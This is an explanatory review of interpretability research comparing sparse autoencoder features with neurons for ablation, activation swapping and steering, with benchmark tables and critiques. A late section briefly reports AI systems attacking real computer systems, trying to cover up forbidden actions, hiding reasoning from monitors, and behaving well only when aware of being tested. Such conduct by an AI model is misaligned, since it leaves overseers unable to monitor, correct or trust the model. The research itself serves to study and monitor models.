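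The Llama SAEs, from a collection called Llama Scope, might have made features look worse than they are. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that each respond to a single token. With Llama Scope, that token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Features from another kind of SAE on the same base model mattered more, as did features from the Gemma Scope SAEs. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also includes results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and neurons were again competitive with features. Quadrupling the size of the 2B model's SAE made little difference.

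The later team reached a different verdict because it used a more suitable kind of neuron and a better way to choose neurons. It also studied much larger and newer models, which may contribute to the difference. These changes do not affect the finding about the biased classifier, where features were more useful because people could interpret them. A circuit of 200 neurons is small for the model, but the researchers say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and to describe them automatically.

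### Neurons for states and capitals

The same researchers looked at a case where neurons might be readable. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

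They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They could also change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions by rescaling one especially influential neuron in the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its natural activation.

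Earlier work used learned features to find similar groups in a different model, so neurons can sometimes support the same kind of explanation. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a separate multiplier for each group, which gave them some freedom to find a good match. The labels are also rough. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers did not run the same test on features in Llama, so their results can't show which units would have controlled the answers better.

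### Some learned features are neurons

Features and neurons may perform alike partly because some of them are nearly the same units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found this overlap in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, 6 to 37 per cent of transcoder features, depending on model size, had encoder and decoder directions that both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features were active so often that they accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations. They were also the features most likely to reappear across training runs with different random seeds.

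This differs from Nanda's result for a one-layer model, where most SAE features were spread over many neurons. The newer design of Gemma's MLPs and the use of transcoders may both contribute to the difference. Depth also matters, since matches were rare in Gemma's early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP's output with the combined output of only its most active neurons. This worked badly until they trained a linear correction. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

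Learned features kept a clear advantage for narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature was active on the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activations but harder to interpret across their whole range, the same weakness that Bricken and colleagues saw in the one-layer model.

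### Isolating one variable

Ablation can show that a model needs a unit, but not that the unit carries only one piece of information. To test that, researchers copy activations from one text to another. Suppose some units represent the country a city is in but not its continent. If a researcher replaces those units' values on a sentence about Paris with their values on a sentence about Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

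Chaudhary and Geiger ran this test on GPT-2 Small with 40 cities. They trained a mask to choose which units to swap, and scored each kind of unit by averaging its accuracy on the country and the continent. They included distributed alignment search (DAS) as an upper reference. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns new directions from examples of the desired result. The table gives the scores when the aim was to change only the country.

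| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Of the four SAEs, only OpenAI's matched the raw coordinates, and both kinds of unit probably failed to separate a city's country from its continent. In layer 1, the mask swapped 89 per cent of the coordinates, and the country then came out right 96 per cent of the time but the continent only 46 per cent. Swapping the whole vector might give a similar result, because it would always change the country and would preserve the continent only when the two cities shared one. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same pattern, with 95 and 51 per cent. The success of DAS shows that the layer does represent the two facts along separable directions.

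*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to larger models and more tasks. One task concerns the carried digit in addition. For 17 + 25, the model has to carry a 1 to reach 42. If the researcher replaces the values of the units for the carry with their values on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the expected output, averaged over layers. The table shows a selection of the results. As before, masks choose the coordinates and SAE features.

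| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of that answer in the list | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried digit | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

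Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features generally fail to improve on "neurons" as units of analysis. They too use "neuron" to mean any coordinate of an activation vector, and these scores come from the residual stream. Neither study tested neurons inside an MLP layer. The result is still bad for SAEs, since residual-stream coordinates should be easier to beat than MLP neurons.

This test does not show that coordinates are good explanations, because a trained mask can combine hundreds of them to control a variable even if none has a readable meaning. Training the mask also requires the researcher to name the variable in advance, which training an SAE does not. When the variable is known, the best units may be neither coordinates nor SAE features. DAS usually did best among the methods in the table. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition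 on the same benchmark, reports substantial further gains from methods that used nonlinear functions in training.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "neurons" means neurons inside an MLP layer, and "coordinates" means coordinates of other activation vectors.

| Study | Features and their site | Compared with | Selection | Intervention | Better units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Knowledge Microscope* | SAE; residual stream and MLP activations | Neurons | Activation for features, integrated gradients for neurons | Set to zero; features through a reconstruction | Features, but reconstruction error uncontrolled |
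| Liu and colleagues | SAE; residual stream | Neurons | Correlation with story ratings | Ablate the whole selected set | Features in two models, level in one |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | SAE; attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | Coordinates | Integrated gradients | Fix units outside or inside the circuit at their averages | Features |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | SAE; attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | Neurons | RelP | Fix units outside or inside the circuit at their averages | About level |
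| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder; MLP layer | Neurons | Highest activation | Replace the MLP's output | Neurons for predictions, features for reconstruction |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | SAE; residual stream | Coordinates | Trained mask | Swap values between texts | Coordinates, level with the best SAE |
| Mueller and colleagues | SAE; residual stream | Coordinates | Trained mask | Swap values between texts | Coordinates in most tests |

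## How well does pinning a feature control what a model writes?

Ablating a unit shows what a model loses without it, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know whether turning a unit up produces the intended change, and little else, on questions that nobody picked to suit it. Golden Gate Claude couldn't show this because it involved only one feature. Later studies steered many features on standard tests and compared the results with simpler methods. Of the methods compared, just telling the model what to write has worked best so far.

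### Anthropic's test on social bias

Five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, more systematically. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias or political ideology from the dictionary of 34 million and steered the model with one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20, while it answered multiple-choice questions. Two of the question sets, MMLU and PubMedQA, test knowledge and so show whether steering has damaged the model. A third, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias. The rest cover opinions on abortion and immigration.

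For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers called this range a "sweet spot" and were surprised that so many features shared it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a feature that does nothing would also leave accuracy intact. The accuracy test alone therefore can't show that a feature has any effect, but on the opinion questions some of the features had large effects within the same range. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47.

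Pinning a feature often affects topics other than the intended one. Pinning the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration. Pinning a feature that is active on concerns about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Raising the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent.

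Some of this spread may come from what the model learned about people rather than from a fault in the features. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in political writing, so steering a model's opinion on one may well shift its opinion on the other. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which fits this explanation. The gender-bias result instead shows the limits of a feature's label. "Gender bias awareness" describes the texts that activate the feature, but those texts don't determine whether strengthening it will make answers more or less biased.

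Turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. At a strength of 5, the second feature lowered the overall score by about 3 per cent and the age-bias score by 17 per cent, without reducing the model's accuracy on BBQ.

All these figures are noisy, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some features may have changed how it understood the question. They concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

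### A contest with simpler methods

Unlike Anthropic's test, which compared steered answers with unsteered ones, *AxBench* compared SAE features with other ways of getting the same result. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, drawing them from automatically generated labels for SAE features. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. For each concept, the researchers tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength using five instructions, and scored it on the other five.

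A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if the score for concept, instruction or fluency is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while pinning a feature for alcohol. The model answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. Its answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave 1.5 overall. With a feature for China pinned, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. That answer scored zero because it included the concept but did not follow the instruction. Many of the answers that made Golden Gate Claude entertaining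 would presumably also score zero.

The table gives a selection of the average scores. Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights on examples | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained to detect the concept and steer towards it | 0.543 |
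| Difference-in-means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds a direction trained only to detect the concept | 0.098 |

The lowest nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers scored zero. Pinning the features did even worse.

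Templeton and colleagues had got better results from features than from difference-in-means, but they used only a few texts per concept. *AxBench* used 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without, and the simpler method, difference-in-means, did slightly better. It beat the SAE feature on 59 per cent of concepts.

The comparison put the SAE feature at a disadvantage in one respect. Every other method worked from the concept's name or from texts written to match it, whereas the SAE feature was fixed in advance and the name was someone else's guess at what it meant. A wrong guess therefore hurt only the SAE feature's results. The researchers accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

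They tried to correct for this by using the 144 texts to choose, for each concept, the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The chosen features were much better detectors. Given one text with the concept and one without, they ranked the text with the concept higher about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the features with matching labels. But they steered the model slightly worse than the label-matched features, scoring 0.157.

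### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature that detects a concept well may be poor at making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that *AxBench* got poor results largely because it steered with the wrong features. The paper distinguishes "input features", which track what the model has just read, from "output features", which influence what it writes next.

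To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for a feature. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then take the token on the list that the model now ranks highest and compute

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

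The output score is this number minus its value without steering. A token far down the ranking has almost no probability, so in practice the score is close to the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list. Measuring it takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at a moderate strength had no recognizable effect. At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as it might after the word "primary". A feature in a late layer promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

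Most features do not score high on both measures. Input features are common in the first half of the model, and output features in the last third. Arad and colleagues counted how often steered text contained tokens from a feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. This difference is partly due to the output score using the same list.

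The *AxBench* task is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept rather than particular tokens. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The figures in the first row and the last four rows are from *AxBench*.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
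| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original run. But in layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain appeared before they filtered out any features. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain this early gain. Within their own run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They didn't rerun the other methods, whose scores might have risen for the same reason the unfiltered scores did.

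The filtered average also covers only concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were scored on every concept on the list. In a random sample from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of features. The higher score is therefore relevant to someone who can choose among the features that work, but not to someone who needs a particular concept whose feature was filtered out.

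### Features with the wrong label

The other weak point in *AxBench* was the labels. Ronge and colleagues show how misleading a label can be. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the public Llama Scope SAEs to test whether Anthropic's findings about Claude would hold on an open model, and at first the findings did hold. One feature in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

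A feature in layer 29 has nearly the same label, "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down strongly, it used other words such as "casket". Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure, and turning it down suppressed the word "exposure" there too.

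In the coffin example, the intervention had exactly the effect that the feature's activity would predict, and only the label was wrong. A judge looking for coffee would have scored the feature as a failure, so a usable feature can do badly on *AxBench* if its label is wrong.

Ronge and colleagues also found that the useful steering strength varied widely. A coefficient of 2 was enough for coffee, while they used 10 for a sadness feature and 15 for a feature for phrases like "would have". Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers did little. The late-layer result conflicts with that of Arad and colleagues, who found their best features in late layers of Gemma. The SAEs may partly explain the conflict, since Cho and colleagues had found that ablating features from Llama Scope often had little lasting effect. The coffee study also rests on a small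 number of hand-picked examples, which show that these failures happen but not how common they are. The researchers argue that even a few failures would matter in a safety-critical system.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of *AxBench* that uses labels from people instead of a language model. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and each tag, they checked how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had that tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

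They pinned these features in Gemma 2 9B, choosing the strength separately for each one. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* (roughly 0.6), where SAE features had scored below 0.2 on the same model. Prompting still did better, and the method failed on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

The better score seems to come mainly from the choice of features and labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with their original labels, the results were close to the low ones in *AxBench*. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising if Arad and colleagues are right about why steering fails. This suggests that a feature that matches a human topic very closely often also influences the output. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing strengths separately as a further change, but *AxBench* also describes choosing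 a strength for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement.

Like Arad and colleagues, they tested only features that had passed a selection. They also started from features and looked for concepts that matched them, whereas a user normally starts from a concept. Their concepts were simpler than those in *AxBench*, and prompting scored higher on them, so the simpler concepts could have made steering look better as well. However, features and prompting got nearly the same rating for including the concept, whereas features with the original labels had scored far below prompting. Easier concepts alone would not obviously close that gap.

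The judge sometimes missed a concept that was present in the answer. With a feature for cavalry pinned, the model explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by writing that "the horse is ready to eat". With one for Spain pinned, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge scored both answers zero on whether they included the concept. Such mistakes lower the scores of methods that introduce a concept indirectly, though a small trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

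### Features built from groups of neurons

The debate about *AxBench* concerns how to get more out of an SAE's features. But an SAE is not the only way to find directions in a model's activations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for sets of neurons that tend to be active together. They collect the activations of an MLP layer's neurons in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

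A ≈ Z Y

The method, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, has no encoder. Each column of Z is a feature, a set of weights over the neurons. The researchers keep only the largest weights in each column and set the others to zero, so each feature involves a limited group of neurons. Y gives the nonnegative amount of each feature on each token, so a researcher can look up which tokens in the data a feature came from.

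To steer with a feature, the researchers amplified it while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that". For every method, they adjusted the strength until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount, measured by KL divergence, so no method could win simply by changing the probabilities more. They tried seven amounts in both directions and kept the best result. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50.

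The neuron groups steered the model better than SAE features in every layer tested, and they often equalled or beat difference-in-means. Some of the SAEs were public, and the researchers trained others on the same data as the neuron groups, with as many features as there were groups. The test against the public SAEs is less fair because it compares 100 neuron groups, which probably capture common topics, with 100 random features from a far larger dictionary, many of which will be narrow. The matched SAEs avoid this problem, but they had only a small collection of activation vectors to train on. SAEs normally train on billions and may do badly with so few. The researchers tried at most 400 groups per layer, so it's unclear whether the method would work with thousands.

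In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each also has some of its own. In one experiment, amplifying the core raised the logit of every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered those of five of the other six days. The neurons specific to Tuesday raised the logit of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered that of every other day by at least 2.2. A researcher who looked at only one core neuron might conclude that it stands for days in general. The model seems to single out a day by combining the core with the neurons specific to that day.

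Shafran and colleagues' results show that good units for steering can lie between a single neuron and an SAE feature. They did not steer with single neurons, so the results don't show how much grouping neurons improves steering. Their groups and SAE features are more alike than they sound, because a feature learned from MLP activations is also a weighted combination of neurons. The methods differ in how they pick the combination.

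### Correcting a model's mistakes

Correcting a model's errors is much harder than making it mention dinosaurs. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use features to correct errors in a medical task. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. By their count, the model recognized 65 of these cases and missed 79. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated urgent from ordinary cases almost perfectly, so the activations contained information that the model often failed to use.

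Researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and found 3,695 features significantly associated with urgent cases. They pinned the top 20 at the average activation those features had in the cases the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 errors and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Neither doubling the pinned values nor pinning random features changed anything.

Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the edit, but there are simpler explanations. Their SAE had 1,455 features active on an average token, compared with fewer than 300 in the far larger dictionaries for Claude, and they trained it on only about 63,000 activation vectors, all from the same 400 cases. It was hardly sparse, and its features may not have been good units. The pins were also weak. Changing 20 features out of more than a thousand to ordinary values may barely move the activation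 vector, and features in Claude usually needed much stronger pins. It is also odd that the edit had no effect at all. The researchers passed the SAE's reconstruction on to later layers, and a poor reconstruction would normally change a few of the 144 answers even without a pin. An error in applying the edit is therefore another possible explanation.

A different edit did change the answers. The researchers took the model's average activation on urgent cases it had recognized, subtracted the average on those it had missed, and added a large multiple of the difference in a later layer. This corrected only 19 of the 79 errors and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct answers. They seem to have computed the difference from the same cases they tested it on, which would make the edit look more effective than it is.

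The count of errors is uncertain. The researchers classified answers by searching for keywords, which missed some answers that recommended urgent care in other words. A better search raised the measured share of urgent cases the model recognized from 45 to 73 per cent. By that measure, around 40 of the 79 "errors" were correct answers, so no intervention could have corrected them. The study is therefore weak evidence against SAE features in general, but better evidence that finding thousands of features associated with a problem doesn't give a researcher a way to fix it.

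### How laboratories use these methods now

Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAE features but still describe steering as "controlled damage", and they think it is less useful in a product than in research, where a successful pin helps confirm that a feature's label is right. Similarly, the laboratories that did much of the work on SAEs have come to use interpretability more to investigate and monitor models than to control what they write.

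In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems that bear directly on making AI safe, with progress measured by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work concerned evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An intervention can be useful here even if it makes the model slightly worse at its job. If researchers suppress the model's representation of being tested and the model then behaves badly, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on knowing that it was being tested.

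Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes from May, includes "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". Like the work of Arad and colleagues, this note looks for good steering features by examining their links to later parts of the model.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. SAE features were central to that plan.

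One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems built on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

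## When can an intervention on a feature mislead?

Suppose a researcher ablates a feature labelled "capital cities" and the model stops naming capitals. The edit caused the change, but it doesn't follow that the model uses the concept in the label. The feature may exist in only one SAE. The researcher may have chosen it with a score that predicts little about its effects. The damage may come from an unusually large activation that has nothing to do with capitals, or the same edit may do something different in another sentence. Several studies from 2026 measured these problems, but they ablated features, not single neurons. We have to infer whether neurons share each problem from how neuron ablation works.

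### Features that belong to one dictionary

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed produces partly different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier comparison on Llama 3 8B in which only 30 per cent of features reappeared. Li's experiment on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, used a stricter test that also required ablating the matching feature in the other SAE to have nearly the same effect.

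Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every feature with one partner in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated the feature and its partner separately on 500 images and compared the two changes in the model's output:

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

Li's limit for a pass, a difference of half the size of the first change, is an error of 0.25.

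| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four partners, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

Even 12 per cent is far above chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li matched each feature with another feature's partner. But a researcher who ablated a random feature from layer 6 would have only about a one-in-eight chance of getting nearly the same result from its partner in another SAE.

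Most failures come from when, or how strongly, the two features are active. Let c be the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ the cosine similarity of their activations across all tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. At the edited layer itself, before any later layer runs, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose the features are equally strong (r = 1) and their directions nearly coincide (c = 0.96). If their activations also agree closely (ρ = 0.95), the error is 0.18 and the pair passes. If the activations agree less well (ρ = 0.7), the error is 0.66 and the pair fails, although the directions are as close as before. This quick calculation mispredicted the final outcome for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting. It can still miss a difference that appears only in later layers. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, on images that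 Li had not used to find the pair.

Feature splitting explains little of the mismatch. When Li replaced the single partner with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passes at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345. A better explanation may be that these SAEs were not very sparse. The layer 6 SAE averaged 552 active features per token, compared with 76 for the setting with the most passes. Three settings are too few to be sure, and language models may behave differently.

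This problem does not arise for neurons within one model, because neuron 300 of a given layer is the same unit for everyone who studies that model. Li cites earlier work comparing two separately trained networks, in which some single units had a match in the other network while others corresponded only as groups. A neuron ablation is therefore easy to repeat on the same model, but its result may not hold for a model trained from a different seed.

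### Scores that find a feature without predicting its effect

Researchers often choose a feature because its activation goes along with some behaviour, such as a correct answer. Guo and colleagues examined what such evidence can establish about an edit. Their central formula gives the average effect of an edit, to a first approximation:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations on a prompt, and F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Δ(H) is the edit, and ∇F(H) is the gradient of F. The formula multiplies the edit by the gradient, much as attribution does for a single feature, and averages the result over prompts (E).

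Correlations and similar scores use H and F(H) but not the gradient, so they can be badly wrong about the effect of an intervention. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation on ordinary text, and the output equals the activation of the second. Raising the first neuron would not change the output, but a regression of the output on that neuron gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1. More ordinary text could not reveal the mistake, because the two neurons would still have the same activations.

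Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. In their data, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. The small number of prompts partly explains this figure, since each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members and so could vary in at most ten directions.

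The researchers then tested predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks ranging from naming capitals to subtraction. They predicted the effect of ablating each feature in two ways, from the gradient and from a regression on the feature's strength at the last token. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the regression in 17 to 35 per cent. The regression scored below 50 per cent partly because it predicted zero effect for the many features active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

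The gradient reliably predicts the effects of only fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed the activations along a feature's direction by five times its highest observed activation, the gradient estimate was badly off for most features. Many of the pins in Claude 3 Sonnet were at least that strong, so a feature's effect at ordinary strength is a poor predictor of what such a pin will do.

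Tiwari and colleagues studied the related mistake of assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can read. A linear probe is a classifier that reads information along one direction in the activations. In their test of deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, the probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

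The table shows the effect of ablating 16 features chosen in different ways. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
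| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed, because ablating the features closest to the probe's direction removed more of the residual stream vector's length (13.9 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the features high in both rankings).

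The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is stronger than the paper's results support. The most effective set of features was chosen using the probe and the features' activations, without any measure of the model's sensitivity. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model evidently used information along that direction. One ranking failed because it ignored how active each feature was. The sensitivity ranking failed for the same reason, since ablating a feature that is already off changes nothing. The formula from Guo and colleagues avoids this error by multiplying the sensitivity by the actual edit.

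The same problem arises with single neurons, as the two-neuron example shows. Morcos and colleagues had already found that a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it. For both SAE features and neurons, the remedy is to intervene, or at least calculate the gradient for that particular edit, and to compare the result with the effects of similar-sized edits to units chosen by another score.

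### Damage from unusually large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations draw attention in later layers to those tokens, but can be almost independent of the text's content. They also dominate the variance of the residual stream. In the middle layers that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

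The researchers trained several SAEs on each model from different seeds and ranked the features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of the models, the most damaging features were less likely than random ones to appear in another SAE. Typically, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 from many different combinations of features. Suppose a massive activation is the vector (100, 0), and the SAE has two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If both have an activation of 83.3, they contribute (50, 66.7) and (50, −66.7), which add up to (100, 0). Ablating the first leaves (50, −66.7), which halves the massive activation but also creates a large component in a direction where the model had none. Another SAE might use a different pair of features, and ablating one of those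 would do different damage.

The researchers split each feature's contribution into a part parallel to PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and removed each separately to find out which part of the edit matters. The table shows the sum of the increases in loss from ablating each of the top 50 features individually.

| Model | Whole feature | Parallel part | Orthogonal part | Orthogonal as share of whole |
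|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.96 | 106.7% |

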